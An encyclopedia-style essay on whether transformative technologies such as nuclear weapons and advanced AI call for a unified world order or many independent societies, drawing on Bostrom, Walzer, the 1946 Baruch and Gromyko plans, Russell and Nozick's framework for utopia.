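# One world order or many independent societies: rival goals for guiding transformative technology

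## What counts as a unified or a pluralist world order

A world order is the arrangement that determines who makes the largest decisions on Earth and who can stop them. Proposals to put that power in one place go back centuries. In the early fourteenth century, Dante wanted a universal monarch to judge quarrels between kings. At the end of the eighteenth, Kant held up a world republic as the ideal but recommended a looser league of free states for the world of his time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* recounts. Both were mainly concerned with war. Since 1945 the argument has increasingly concerned transformative technology, meaning technology that could change the distribution of power or humanity's chances of survival. The main examples have been nuclear weapons, then molecular manufacturing (building products atom by atom), and now advanced AI.

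The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines a history in which one such technology, the atomic bomb, was easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. The imagined one needs only a battery, a metal object and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because any inventive science student could eventually work out the method, and a ban on nuclear physics in one country would fail because scientists elsewhere would repeat the discovery. In the scenario Bostrom calls optimistic, governments confiscate glass and batteries and enforce the ban with informers, house raids and on-the-spot executions, but still lose cities to extortionists, nihilists and people who want to see what would happen. In the pessimistic scenario, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons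 until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

Three conditions expose the world to such an invention, and Bostrom calls them together the "semi-anarchic default condition". States cannot watch their citizens closely enough to stop every small group, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their own security is at stake, and a few people would destroy civilization even at ruinous cost to themselves. An authority with the power to monitor everyone and overrule any state would end that condition.

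The rival answer is to arrange the world so that no single act and no single government can reach everybody. There would be many independent societies, with enough distance between them, or strong enough defences or agreements, to keep a disaster in one from spreading to the others. This looks weak against the glass-and-battery bomb, since the bomb works everywhere and there may be no possible defence, but it looks considerably better against a dangerous government. Bostrom concedes that if a pernicious ideology captured a world government, political progress might end, because the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way. He offers no verdict on the overall balance.

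### From a world state to separate societies

In a unified world order, one authority can settle the most important questions for the whole world. In a pluralist world order, many societies keep real independence, with or without a small set of shared rules. Either order may be democratic or undemocratic, and neither requires a capital city or a parliament.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined the most general form of the unified extreme, a singleton, as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine (an AI far more capable than any human) could qualify. So could a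 moral code, if its followers favoured one another so consistently that holdouts found it in their interest to join. A conventional world government is only one kind of singleton, and Bostrom does not apply the term to a government of the whole Earth if independent space colonies lie within reach.

Many political arrangements fall between the extremes. The political theorist Michael Walzer (1999), in *International Society*, arranged seven possible regimes from most to least centralized. He judged each by how well it could promote peace, distributive justice, cultural pluralism and individual freedom, and warned that these aims conflict with one another.

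A world state, which connects every person on Earth directly to the centre, is at the centralized end of the line, whether a monarch or an electorate controls it. War between states would be impossible because no separate states would remain, and Walzer grants that a world state would have the capacity, if perhaps not the will, to redistribute wealth across the globe. He fears more for groups than for individuals, because a world state would need a political culture of its own to secure its citizens' loyalty, and some religions and cultures survive only by keeping a degree of separation that centralized rule over everyone could not allow.

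A hegemon lets other nations exist but rules over them. A world with one dominant power is called unipolar. Walzer's model of hegemony is the Roman peace. Ottoman rulers gave religious communities partial legal autonomy, and he considers this kind of imperial arrangement the most stable regime of toleration in world history. But the empire grants this autonomy and can revoke it.

In a federation, a constitution replaces subjection. Member states give up sovereignty but keep guaranteed powers, roughly as American states do. Walzer expects the members to become more alike, because the same code of rights and the same courts would bind them all. He also points out that peoples who had no state when the federation formed would have no guaranteed place in it.

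A treaty body with one enforcement power is narrower. Bostrom sketches one for nuclear weapons, in which a global institution orders every state to disarm, inspects them all, and perhaps keeps an arsenal in case a state violates the ban. The international relations theorist Alexander Wendt, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that even a world state could be about this limited, pooling organized violence while leaving culture, the economy and local politics alone. Such a body is as unified as a world state on weapons, but its members can differ as much as they like on everything else. By Bostrom's definition it is not yet a singleton if it cannot tax or redraw borders. Still, a body that held the only arsenal might not stay narrow for long, because no member could safely refuse a demand for wider powers. The philosopher Debra Satz calls the contrast between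 sovereign states and a centralized world state "too crude", and Thomas Pogge would divide final authority between states and a global body by subject.

Orders with no common ruler come further along. A multipolar world has several powers, none able to dominate the rest. Its most minimal form is what theorists call anarchy, in which states sign treaties that no third party can enforce. Walzer objects that anarchy does not last, because war leads to conquest and empire, and empire leads to oppression, rebellion, secession and then war again. He prefers a heavily restrained version, in which global organizations, citizens' associations that work across borders, and regional unions on the European model constrain states without any of them becoming a single centre of power. He admits that when a massacre begins in such a world, many agents could intervene but none has a duty to, so everyone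 may wait too long.

In *We Will Need to Be Lucky* (2026), the international relations scholar Barry Buzan believes the world is already moving towards what he calls deep pluralism. Wealth, power, knowledge and cultural authority are spreading well beyond the West, and no state will have the means or the legitimacy to dominate all the others. He expects the great powers to be defensive and inward-looking, with no wish to take over the world, and fears that shared problems will go unmanaged. Some work on AI casts doubt on how stable such an order would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race could leave rivals unsure who is ahead and afraid of being overtaken. Analysts since Thucydides have counted shifts in power among the causes of war. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI could concentrate almost all global power in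 one country, one company or even one person. If that is right, a balance of powers could become a unified order that nobody had agreed to.

Fully separate societies are more pluralist than even anarchy, because hostile states under anarchy can still reach one another. Strict separation requires distances so great that no society can affect any other. Bostrom allows that many singletons could coexist in the universe under those conditions. The universe as a whole could therefore be about as pluralist as possible, even though each society in it may be a unified order that nobody can leave.

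### Centres of power, ways of life and exit

The oddity arises because centralization is only one of the things at issue. How many centres of power a world has, how varied its ways of life are, and whether anyone can leave are separate questions.

A world order with a single centre could permit great variety. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and might contain an enormous range of agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. A superintelligent singleton could enforce a few background conditions, such as security, so discreetly that its inhabitants hardly noticed, and it might cultivate internal diversity on purpose. Walzer, by contrast, predicts that a world state would repress public expressions of difference. But he generalizes from states run by people, which depend on loyalty, and Bostrom cautions against assuming that every singleton would behave like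 a large human bureaucracy. How far they disagree depends on whether an enforcer could do without its subjects' allegiance, which has never been tested.

Many centres can also end up much the same. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's argument that predominant cultures tend to entrench themselves, so competition gradually fills the world with cultures that are good at entrenchment, without any ruler having to intend it. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of proposals for a world reshaped by advanced AI, raises a similar worry that value systems that spread faster or prosper more could crowd out the rest, even where everybody is free to leave. Bostrom would call a world whose cultures had all converged on the same basic values a singleton, with or without a government, but it is clearer to describe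 that world as having many centres and little variety.

The option to leave a state matters because it limits what a bad ruler can do. Bostrom lists emigration among the processes that contain the damage when one state goes wrong, along with foreign intervention, the spread of technology from abroad and the example of better-run neighbours. None of these would operate in a bad singleton. Walzer has the same worry about even a decent global federation. Americans who get no redress at home can appeal to the United Nations or move to another country, but citizens of a global union could do neither. Having many states does not guarantee the option to leave, however, since all of them might close their borders.

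Pluralists who take exit seriously therefore tend to want a framework, meaning the minimal common rules and enforcement that let different societies coexist and let people leave them. Robert Nozick worked out the classic version in 1974. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that some power must be able to override any community that traps its members, and that nobody can leave that power's jurisdiction. In this one respect, the framework is itself a unified order. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is then about how much the framework may do and how to stop it from doing more. Its role could grow in surprising ways. The survey mentions the possibility of digital minds designed never to want to leave, however badly their lives go, in which case the enforcer would need a say over what kinds of mind anyone may create.

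### A final goal or a stage on the way

Two people can favour the same world order but want it to last for different lengths of time. Jürgen Habermas reads Kant's league of free states as a transitional stage towards a world republic. Someone else might accept a single authority for a dangerous century and hope for a pluralist order afterwards.

These questions belong to macrostrategy, the study of how present choices affect the very long-run future of civilization. *Macrostrategy research*, by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes the field as a loosely connected set of efforts whose participants have yet to agree on a name for it. MacAskill's *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) argues for aiming at an intermediate state, which he calls viatopia, from which society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look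 like. He contrasts this with utopianism, which picks an ideal end-state and has a poor record of picking well, and with fixing the most urgent problem and then the next, which gives little guidance when many huge problems arrive together. His provisional list of what viatopia needs includes very low catastrophic risk, the ability to coordinate to avoid war, a wide range of futures still open, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these conditions. He does not specify in this list how many centres of power there should be. A summary of a 2026 interview with him, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, includes the distribution of power among the key unanswered questions.

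A world order is a temporary stage only if people can later leave it. Lock-in would prevent that by making values or institutions so durable that later generations cannot change them. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists developments that could have extremely persistent effects, including AI-enforced institutions, a global concentration of power, the settlement of space and the first immortal beings. In the underlying paper, *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill's considered guess is that the expected variance in the value of the future, roughly how much is still undecided, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover.

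The danger is clearest under a unified order. Bostrom thinks that a singleton with good enough surveillance and mind control might be perpetually stable, so a world authority that took power for an emergency might never have to give it back. Pluralists face a milder form of the problem, because a rule that nobody may ever impose permanent rules is itself permanent. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* suggests using constitutions as a model, since they are hard but not impossible to amend, though it concedes that there is no sharp line between "hard to change" and "locked in". MacAskill draws a comparison with the US Constitutional Convention, which he says fixed a process of deliberation and left room for experiment.

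### Whether plurality is safer, and whether it is more appealing

Those who want a plural future make two claims for it: that it is safer, and that more people would want it.

The claim about safety depends heavily on the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with defending. Independent societies can protect themselves if defence is easy, but if an attack takes only materials as easy to get as glass and a battery, each additional society that cannot police its own members is another possible source of disaster. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* traces much of the apparent disagreement over ideal futures to this balance. People who expect defence to have the advantage find multipolar worlds attractive, while people who expect offence to have it may settle reluctantly for a singleton as the only order that would hold. Which order is safer also depends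 on the danger in question. Bostrom's case for a singleton is that it could end arms races and other contests that rival powers cannot end by themselves, and his main worry is that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad with it. Evidence that plural worlds recover well from bad governments is therefore little help in judging whether they would survive a sufficiently destructive weapon.

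Appeal is harder to test, because it depends on what people value as well as on what would happen. Walzer supports pluralism but acknowledges that it means giving up hope of ending war everywhere and forever, or of making the world more equal through a single act of legislation. Someone who values peace far above independence could reasonably choose differently. And if a single authority could shelter thousands of ways of life, variety alone would be no reason to reject it. The liberal pluralists in the 2026 survey object instead that no one should have the power to impose a way of life on others. They would accept even a uniform world if everyone had freely chosen it.

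## World government after the atomic bomb, 1945 to 1951

Within a year of the first atomic explosion, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over whether an international body should own the most dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. The United States had destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later. On 18 August, *Atom Bomb* (1945), an editorial in the American weekly The Nation, demanded a conference to set up a world government and described the choice as "one world or none". In 1946 the Federation of American Scientists, which grew out of the wartime bomb project, published a paperback with the same words as its title. The contributors included Albert Einstein, Niels Bohr and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The book cost a dollar and sold 100,000 copies, according to *Revisiting One World or None*,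 which Ivan Oelrich wrote for the federation in 2007 to introduce a reissue.

### How the scientists argued for world government

The argument starts with a claim about states. Einstein, in *Control of Atomic Bomb*, an article from the autumn of 1945, wrote that the bomb had created no new problem and had only made an old one more urgent. As long as sovereign nations possess great power, he held, wars are inevitable. He would not say when the next one would come, only that it was sure to. (Time's *Einstein on Politics* reported that Raymond Swing had ghost-written the article.)

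The scientists insisted that there was no secret to keep about the bomb, since any technically advanced country with enough resources could repeat their work. They also saw no defence once a single aircraft or missile could destroy a city. Oppenheimer's essay in the book added that atomic weapons made destruction much cheaper. A country that tried to keep a monopoly would therefore only frighten others into ending it. The Nation asked Americans to imagine how such a monopoly looked from Moscow or Chungking, and predicted an era of "desperate competition in destruction".

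A war at the end of such a race would be atomic. In 1945 Einstein guessed that it might kill perhaps two-thirds of humanity, but that enough thinking people and books would remain to rebuild civilization. Two years later, in *Atomic War or Peace* (Einstein, 1947), he was gloomier and expected little civilization to survive.

The new United Nations could not prevent this, because it could act against an aggressor only if all the great powers agreed. So control of the weapon had to pass to a body above the states. In his essay for the 1946 book, Einstein wrote that he was "convinced there is only one way out", through a supranational organization (quoted in Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein’s Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*). Oppenheimer agreed in a lecture that year that permanent peace would require world government, and that without peace there would be atomic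 war.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, the claim that war between armed sovereign states is certain, which has the least support. The rest follows fairly easily if that claim is true, but the argument is weak from the start if the bomb itself could make such wars less likely. Oelrich notes that the book's contributors thought nuclear deterrence much less certain and less powerful than it later seemed to be. The last step also has a gap, because taking one weapon away from states is a much smaller change than founding a government over them.

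In 1945 Einstein proposed that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain pool all their military strength in a world government. He wanted the Soviet Union to write the first draft of the constitution, to calm Soviet suspicions about the bomb. Smaller nations could join or stay out. The government could intervene in countries where a minority oppressed a majority and so created the kind of instability that leads to war. He named Argentina and Spain as examples but exempted the Soviet Union, though he acknowledged that a minority ruled there too. By 1947 he hoped to restrict the government to security. Voters would elect its representatives by secret ballot, and its soldiers would serve away from their home regions. No member could secede, and Einstein admitted that this rule carried a risk of civil war.

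### The American plan for international control

Oppenheimer worked on a narrower plan. In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority. A group of consultants led by Oppenheimer wrote most of its report, which appeared in March. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history that looks for lessons for later technologies such as AI, describes the report as the most detailed American plan for international control.

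The consultants assumed that inspection alone would fail. They proposed that a United Nations agency, the Atomic Development Authority, should own and run every dangerous activity, meaning any with a military application. It would mine and refine all the world's uranium, produce all the fissionable material, operate reactors and conduct research, including research on weapons. Countries could still run power stations under licence, using fuel that the authority supplied. Ownership would make cheating easier to recognize, because any uranium plant not run by the authority would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

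The consultants also proposed that the authority spread its plants among many countries in a "strategic balance", so that no country would have a decisive lead if the system broke down and governments seized the plants on their soil. They meant this to reassure any state that feared that joining would leave it exposed.

The United States would transfer its knowledge, materials and factories in phases, and would continue its atomic work until the authority existed. The report did not settle whether the existing bombs would then be given to the United Nations or scrapped. Zaidi and Dafoe think the vagueness was probably deliberate, since both options had determined opponents.

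A more serious weakness was technical. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by adding a different isotope, making it useless for bombs but still usable for power. They conceded that a country with enough skill could reverse the process. Other scientists and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, objected almost at once, and denaturing has never worked well enough to rely on. Without it, every power station a country ran itself was a potential source of bomb material, and the line between safe and dangerous activities was much less clear than the plan required.

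President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present an American plan to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the earlier report and rewrote parts of it. He presented his version in June 1946. Private companies would do the mining and refining, and the authority would own or manage only what was potentially dangerous to world security and license or inspect everything else. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to block it.

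Baruch treated the veto as the central issue, while Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the secretary of commerce, Henry Wallace, thought it largely irrelevant. Wallace argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would be free to take any action they thought necessary, including war, whatever the voting rules were. That seems right, since abolishing the veto would have made the penalties lawful without making them any safer to impose on the Soviet Union.

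The order of the steps mattered more. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of raw materials, including those in the Soviet Union. Wallace pointed out that the Soviets' only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium and thorium. Baruch was asking them to disclose this information before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could have collected the information and then abandoned the process, losing little.

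### The Soviet counterproposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that put disarmament first. All countries would promise never to make or use atomic weapons, and any country that had them, which at the time meant only the United States, would destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Violations would be a "crime against humanity", but each country would set the penalties under its own laws. One committee would arrange exchanges of scientific information and another would oversee compliance, both under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would keep its veto.

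Each government could easily see the other's plan as a bid for dominance. American officials relied on the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe because their own forces were shrinking, and Gromyko's plan would have removed the bomb but left the army. To Moscow, Baruch's plan meant foreign inspectors on Soviet territory and punishments that it could not block, while the Americans kept their bombs until late in the process and their expertise permanently. Einstein thought the Soviet leaders also had a political reason to object, because they owed their power to the structure of their society and believed that it could not survive under a supranational authority.

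Even two well-meaning governments would have had trouble agreeing on inspections. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States that nobody was building a secret bomb would also have given it a great deal of information about how to attack the Soviet Union, and less thorough ones might have missed the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme could have given Washington enough information without seeming to Moscow like a threat to its existence.

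The governments were not especially well-meaning either. Historians generally think that Gromyko's plan was propaganda and that Baruch preferred no deal to a compromise. Stalin had committed himself to building a Soviet bomb after August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would never have given it up.

The commission voted in December 1946, with ten members in favour and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Everyone understood the abstentions as a veto, since no scheme could work without the Soviet Union. The count also suggests why Moscow cared so much about the veto, as it could expect to lose most votes decided by majority. By mid-1947 Oppenheimer himself was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks.

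Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy would probably not have saved international control, because it had too many independent reasons to fail. They warn against drawing a general law from a single case. But the failure is some evidence that an obvious common danger is not enough to make rivals accept a common authority. The danger was about as obvious as it could be, and two of the powers had just been wartime allies.

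### Bertrand Russell and unity by threat

By 1947 Einstein was willing to found a world government without the Soviet Union. It would keep no military secrets, allow Soviet observers at every session and leave a place open for the Soviet Union to join. He admitted that the plan was dangerous. He insisted that the government must not become an alliance against the Soviet Union, whereas the philosopher Bertrand Russell was prepared to use force.

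Russell's own texts are more complicated than the usual account that he wanted to bomb the Soviet Union into a world state. In *The Bomb and Civilization*, published on 18 August (Russell, 1945), his first choice was an international authority that would control all uranium and have the sole power to make atomic bombs. He feared that this was "Utopian", since neither Washington nor Moscow would pool its weapons. His second choice was for the United States to use its temporary lead to disarm every country that would not enter a close military alliance with it. "If one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief", he wrote, but he expected respect for international justice to prevent the Americans from trying. Two weeks later he told a friend, Gamel Brenan, that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, but that he would not dream of advocating it.

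He did come to advocate threatening Russia with war. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a strong enough alliance could offer Russia membership and threaten war if it refused. He was inclined to think Russia would give in. If it did not, he thought the world might survive the war and emerge with a single government. A columnist in The Spectator (1947), who heard him make a similar case that month, reported that it shocked some of the liberals present.

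Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, defends Russell against the cruder charge by distinguishing calls for war from calls to threaten war. Perkins also classifies calls to threaten war by whether the speaker expects the threat to work. Until 1948 Russell said publicly that he expected it to work. Then a communist coup in Czechoslovakia and continued Soviet resistance to the Baruch Plan shook his confidence. In March 1948 he still favoured the threat but offered "no opinion" on whether Moscow would yield. In a private letter that May he wrote that "Communism must be wiped out", and that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. Perkins considers this letter the only clear case of Russell supporting an ultimatum he expected to fail.

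The distinction matters more for judging Russell's character than for defending his policy. Russell later accepted that anyone who makes a threat must be prepared to have the bluff called, and the war he had in mind would probably not have been brief. Zaidi and Dafoe put the American stockpile at around seven bombs in January 1946, when military planners were assuming 196, and at fewer than twenty in 1947. Secrecy kept even Truman from knowing how few there were. Russell was proposing to risk millions of lives on an American advantage that he could not verify.

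Russell made his best-known forecast in the same period. In "The Future of Mankind" he predicted that, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs", one of three things would happen before the end of the century: human life, and perhaps all life on the planet, would end; civilization would fall back into barbarism after a catastrophic loss of population; or a single government with a monopoly of all the major weapons of war would unite the world. UnHerd (2021) dates the essay to 1950, when it appeared in his collection *Unpopular Essays*, but Perkins cites an essay with that title in *The New Leader* of 6 March 1948. In that 1948 essay, Russell declined to say whether the Soviets would give way.

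### Despotism, community and a hostile majority

The oldest objection came from Kant, who warned in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that laws lose their force as a government extends its reach, so that a universal monarchy would become a soulless despotism and then collapse into anarchy. He preferred separate states, even with the constant danger of war between them, and saw differences of language and religion as nature's way of keeping them apart. Modern communications and weapons weakened his claim that a world government would collapse, but this made the prospect of despotism more frightening, since a despotism that could hold the world together might never end.

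"Do I fear tyranny of a World Government? Of course I do", Einstein wrote, but he added that he feared another war still more. Russell appealed to history, observing in a passage from *Unpopular Essays* (reproduced in the BRS Quarterly) that societies almost always establish some sort of government first and try to make it compatible with personal liberty later. This is true of many states, but they had neighbours, so their subjects could flee, borrow ideas from abroad or hope for foreign help. The subjects of a world government would have none of these options.

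The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr objected to world government for a different reason. He did not oppose wider political order, and *The Peril and Promise of World Community* (Sabella) describes him as believing that modern conditions made an attempt at global community all but inevitable. By October 1942 he was already criticizing both the idealists who wanted a single global government after the war and the realists who doubted that it was possible (Niebuhr 1942). His 1949 essay "The Illusion of World Government" argued that nobody can create a government by decree, and that governments have only a limited ability to bind a community together. People obey laws mostly because they already share loyalties, customs and a history. Police can deal with a minority of lawbreakers, but they cannot hold together a society whose main parts do not trust one another. The American constitution,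 which supporters of world government liked to cite, had strengthened a union that already existed.

Niebuhr also attacked the scientists' reliance on fear. He thought that fear of a common enemy had often united peoples, but he knew of no case in which peoples had formed a community because they feared each other. Einstein had written hopefully in 1945 that the bomb might frighten humanity into bringing order to its international affairs. The negotiations of 1946 supported Niebuhr's view, since fear of the bomb did not produce an agreement. By 1947 Einstein had decided that an appeal to reason was not enough and that the cause of peace needed the zeal of a religion.

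Niebuhr's objection is weaker against narrow proposals. An agency that owned uranium mines would have needed the steady cooperation of a few governments rather than the loyalty of everyone on Earth. The proposal for such an agency failed to win even that cooperation, though disagreement over the order of disarmament contributed as much to the failure as the lack of a sense of community.

Many people in the late 1940s feared that the other side would run any world body. Moscow had the commission's votes as evidence. In the United States, the former Trotskyist Burnham (1947) included a chapter titled "World Government or World Empire?" in *The Struggle for the World* and saw only two real alternatives, communist conquest or an order led by the United States. Russell came close to this view. Time's *Bright Eyed Rationalism* quotes him as saying that world government was impossible unless communism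 fell or conquered the whole world. Anyone who believed this had good reason to support a unified world order in principle but resist every proposal for one that the other side might accept.

### What the nuclear record shows

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, though Groves had usually predicted it would take twenty years. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The American and Soviet arsenals grew to more than 10,000 weapons by 1959. The scientists were therefore right that the bomb could not be kept secret and that an arms race would follow. But no world government emerged, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

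Russell's forecast failed, since the century ended without any of his three outcomes. He made an exception for something "quite unforeseeable", but that hardly excuses the failure, because deterrence between two armed rivals was foreseeable in 1948. Einstein's claim is harder to judge because he gave no date, so however long the peace lasts, someone can always reply that war is still coming. But he also wrote that the powers could avert war only by quickly creating a world government, and the following decades are strong evidence against that.

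The absence of nuclear war so far is weaker evidence against a more modest claim, that a world of sovereign nuclear powers runs a serious risk of one every year. Suppose the chance of nuclear war had been the same each year since the first Soviet test, 77 years ago. At 10 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one until now would be about 3 in 10,000, so the record all but rules out a risk that high. At 2 per cent it would be about 21 per cent, and at 1 per cent about 46 per cent. An annual risk of 1 per cent is therefore quite compatible with the peace so far, yet at that rate the chance of avoiding nuclear war for another 500 years would be less than 1 per cent. The real risk rises and falls, so these figures show only that one long period without nuclear war is limited evidence that the annual risk is low.

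The near misses give some reason to think the risk was not tiny. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and by some accounts the captain wanted to prepare it for firing until another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, dissuaded him. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. It is hard to say how close either episode came to war, since Petrov's superiors might have waited for radar confirmation and a single torpedo might not have led to a general nuclear exchange. Still, the world's survival does not show that the crises were safe. If five crises had each carried a one-in-ten chance of war, the world would have had a 59 per cent chance of getting through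 all of them.

States kept their sovereignty and found ways to live with the bomb, an outcome that "one world or none" left out. They relied partly on deterrence and partly on limited agreements, such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the international inspections that support it. This was a pluralist order with few shared rules. Oelrich concludes that nuclear dangers do not require a world government, although he was alarmed by the thousands of warheads that the United States and Russia still kept on high alert.

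Oelrich's introduction also warns against taking comfort from the Cold War. The scientists had imagined several wary nuclear powers with shifting alliances. Instead, two blocs faced each other for forty years, but Oelrich thought that by 2007 the world had begun to resemble the one the scientists feared. Most of the evidence that deterrence works comes from the two-bloc period.

We can't use the historical record to compare world government with a world of independent states, because world government was never tried. A world government founded in 1946 would have had Stalin as one of its three main partners, and it might have brought tyranny, civil war or a lasting peace. The world of independent states has survived this particular weapon for eight decades, with some luck.

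The difficulty of making bomb material helped deterrence work, because it left decisions about the bomb to a few governments, each with cities of its own to lose. In *One World or None*, the physicist Edward Condon wrote about the opposite case, in which modern technology lets small groups or even individuals do enormous damage. Bostrom's hypothetical bomb made from glass and a battery is an extreme version of the same worry, and the record of deterrence between governments offers little reassurance about it.

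## Nozick's framework for many communities, 1974

The American philosopher Robert Nozick arrived at a plural order by starting from what kind of society people would want to live in, whereas advocates of world government in the 1940s had started from the danger of war. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a minimal state, which only protects people against violence, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. In the third and final part, which grew out of a talk at a 1969 symposium on utopia, he responds to the complaint that nobody would fight for anything so dull. He argues that the minimal state is a framework within which people can found any sort of community, join one that will accept them, and leave it. He seems to have had a single country in mind, but later writers have extended the idea to the whole world.

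### Why one society would not suit everyone

*A Framework for Utopia*, the third part of the book, lists three dozen people, including Einstein, Bertrand Russell, Elizabeth Taylor, Yogi Berra, Emma Goldman and the Buddha. Nozick invites the reader to describe the society that would be best for all of them. He asks whether it would be rural or urban, whether it would be secure or adventurous, and whether it would have marriage, private property, and one religion or many.

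Nozick's case for many communities needs more than the fact that people differ, because one tolerant city might have room for many ways of life. He also needs the claim that the best lives for different people are too unlike to fit into any single community. He supports this claim with examples rather than proof, but it is plausible. Someone who wants to live where everybody shares a faith cannot do so in a city that tolerates every faith.

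Even if a single best society exists, Nozick argues, people still have to find it, and he doubts that anyone could work it out in advance, because people are so complicated. He prefers what he calls a filter device, a process that generates many candidates and eliminates the bad ones. People try out communities, abandon or modify those they dislike, and copy those that work. As communities improve, so do the proposals for new ones. People can also revive a rejected idea when circumstances change, which biological evolution cannot easily do.

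This filter selects good communities only if people stay because they are happy. When people stay because leaving is hard, it selects communities that are good at keeping them in.

### Worlds that anyone may leave

Nozick removes that difficulty in a thought experiment in which a person can create a world, inhabitants included, by imagining it. Every rational inhabitant has the same power, so anyone who dislikes the world can imagine another and go there, and the inhabitants of the new world can do the same. Nozick calls a world that all its rational inhabitants may leave in this way an association, and one that some of them may not leave an "east-berlin".

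An association is stable if no member can imagine another association that he would rather live in and that he believes would last. No one could rule a stable association as an exploitative monarch, because everyone else would leave for a copy of it without the monarch. More generally, a stable association cannot contain any group whose members would all do better on their own, since that group would secede. A related idea in game theory is the core, the set of arrangements that no group can improve on for all its members by acting alone.

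Suppose nine people can produce 90 units of whatever they value, and 95 if Ann joins them. If Ann demands 20, the nine keep only 75 and will do better without her. The most she can get is 5, the amount she adds, which economists call her marginal contribution. But she need not settle for much less, because she can imagine any number of similar groups. If one offers her 3, another would gain by offering 4, and the bidding continues until she gets about 5. Nozick concludes that everyone in a stable association receives their marginal contribution, as in an ideal competitive market, unless the members unanimously prefer another rule, such as equal shares.

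People can also gain from one another's company without making anyone worse off. Nozick therefore expects stable associations to bring together people with varied talents who enjoy what the others can do.

Nozick admits that his reasoning is informal and that he has not shown that any stable association exists. In one of his examples, a community of *n* people produces *n*² units and divides them equally. Each person gets 10 units in a community of ten but 11 in a community of eleven, so everyone keeps leaving for a larger one. A community of ten also couldn't give each member their marginal contribution. Each adds 19 units (100 minus 81), which would require 190 units when the community has only 100.

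The thought experiment also needs a rule against cheating, because a creator could otherwise imagine slaves who want nothing more than to be slaves in that world, and they would never leave. Nozick forbids anyone to imagine a world in a way they know will make its inhabitants want to live there more than anywhere else.

### What changes in the real world

Real people cannot create companions who appreciate them. They have to find out which communities exist, pay to move, and hope that one will admit them. Unlike imagined worlds, which compete only for members, real communities can invade one another. Some will also try to keep their members from learning about the alternatives.

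These differences seriously weaken the argument, as Bader shows in *The framework for utopia*. In the thought experiment, people stay in a world only if they can think of nowhere better that would last. Real people may stay because moving costs too much, because someone threatens them, or because they wrongly believe that a better community would collapse. Bader suggests that a state with more than minimal powers might therefore bring people closer to the communities they want, for instance by making it cheaper to move.

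Nozick recognizes how hard leaving can be for someone who has spent decades in a community and then watches it change. His remedy is to let new members insist, when they join, on a contract requiring the community to compensate them if it later departs from an agreed structure. That would help adults with foresight and bargaining power, but not people born into the community, who had no chance to negotiate terms beforehand.

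The framework would also do little for people whom no community wants. In the thought experiment, no association admits anyone who takes more than he gives. Real communities could be more generous, and a kibbutz could require all its members to share. But Nozick would not oblige any community to take in a stranger who needs expensive care. Wolff, in *Robert Nozick, Libertarianism, And Utopia*, objects that for many of the old, the sick and the poor, the minimal state looks more like a nightmare than a dream.

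### How strong the common enforcer must be

Nozick allows communities to be far stricter than the state around them. They may ban books, regulate sex and refuse to let members opt out of their rules. They may believe that everyone on Earth should live as they do, provided they rely on persuasion. He uses the term "imperialistic" utopians for people who would spread their ideal by force, and the framework has to stop them.

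He gives this job to a central authority, which would keep communities from seizing one another's people or property, settle disputes that they could not settle peacefully, and enforce each person's right to leave. An authority that strong would itself need to be controlled, but Nozick writes that he has nothing special to add on this to the standard literature on federations and checks and balances. This is a large omission for a pluralist, because everyone's independence depends on keeping the authority under control.

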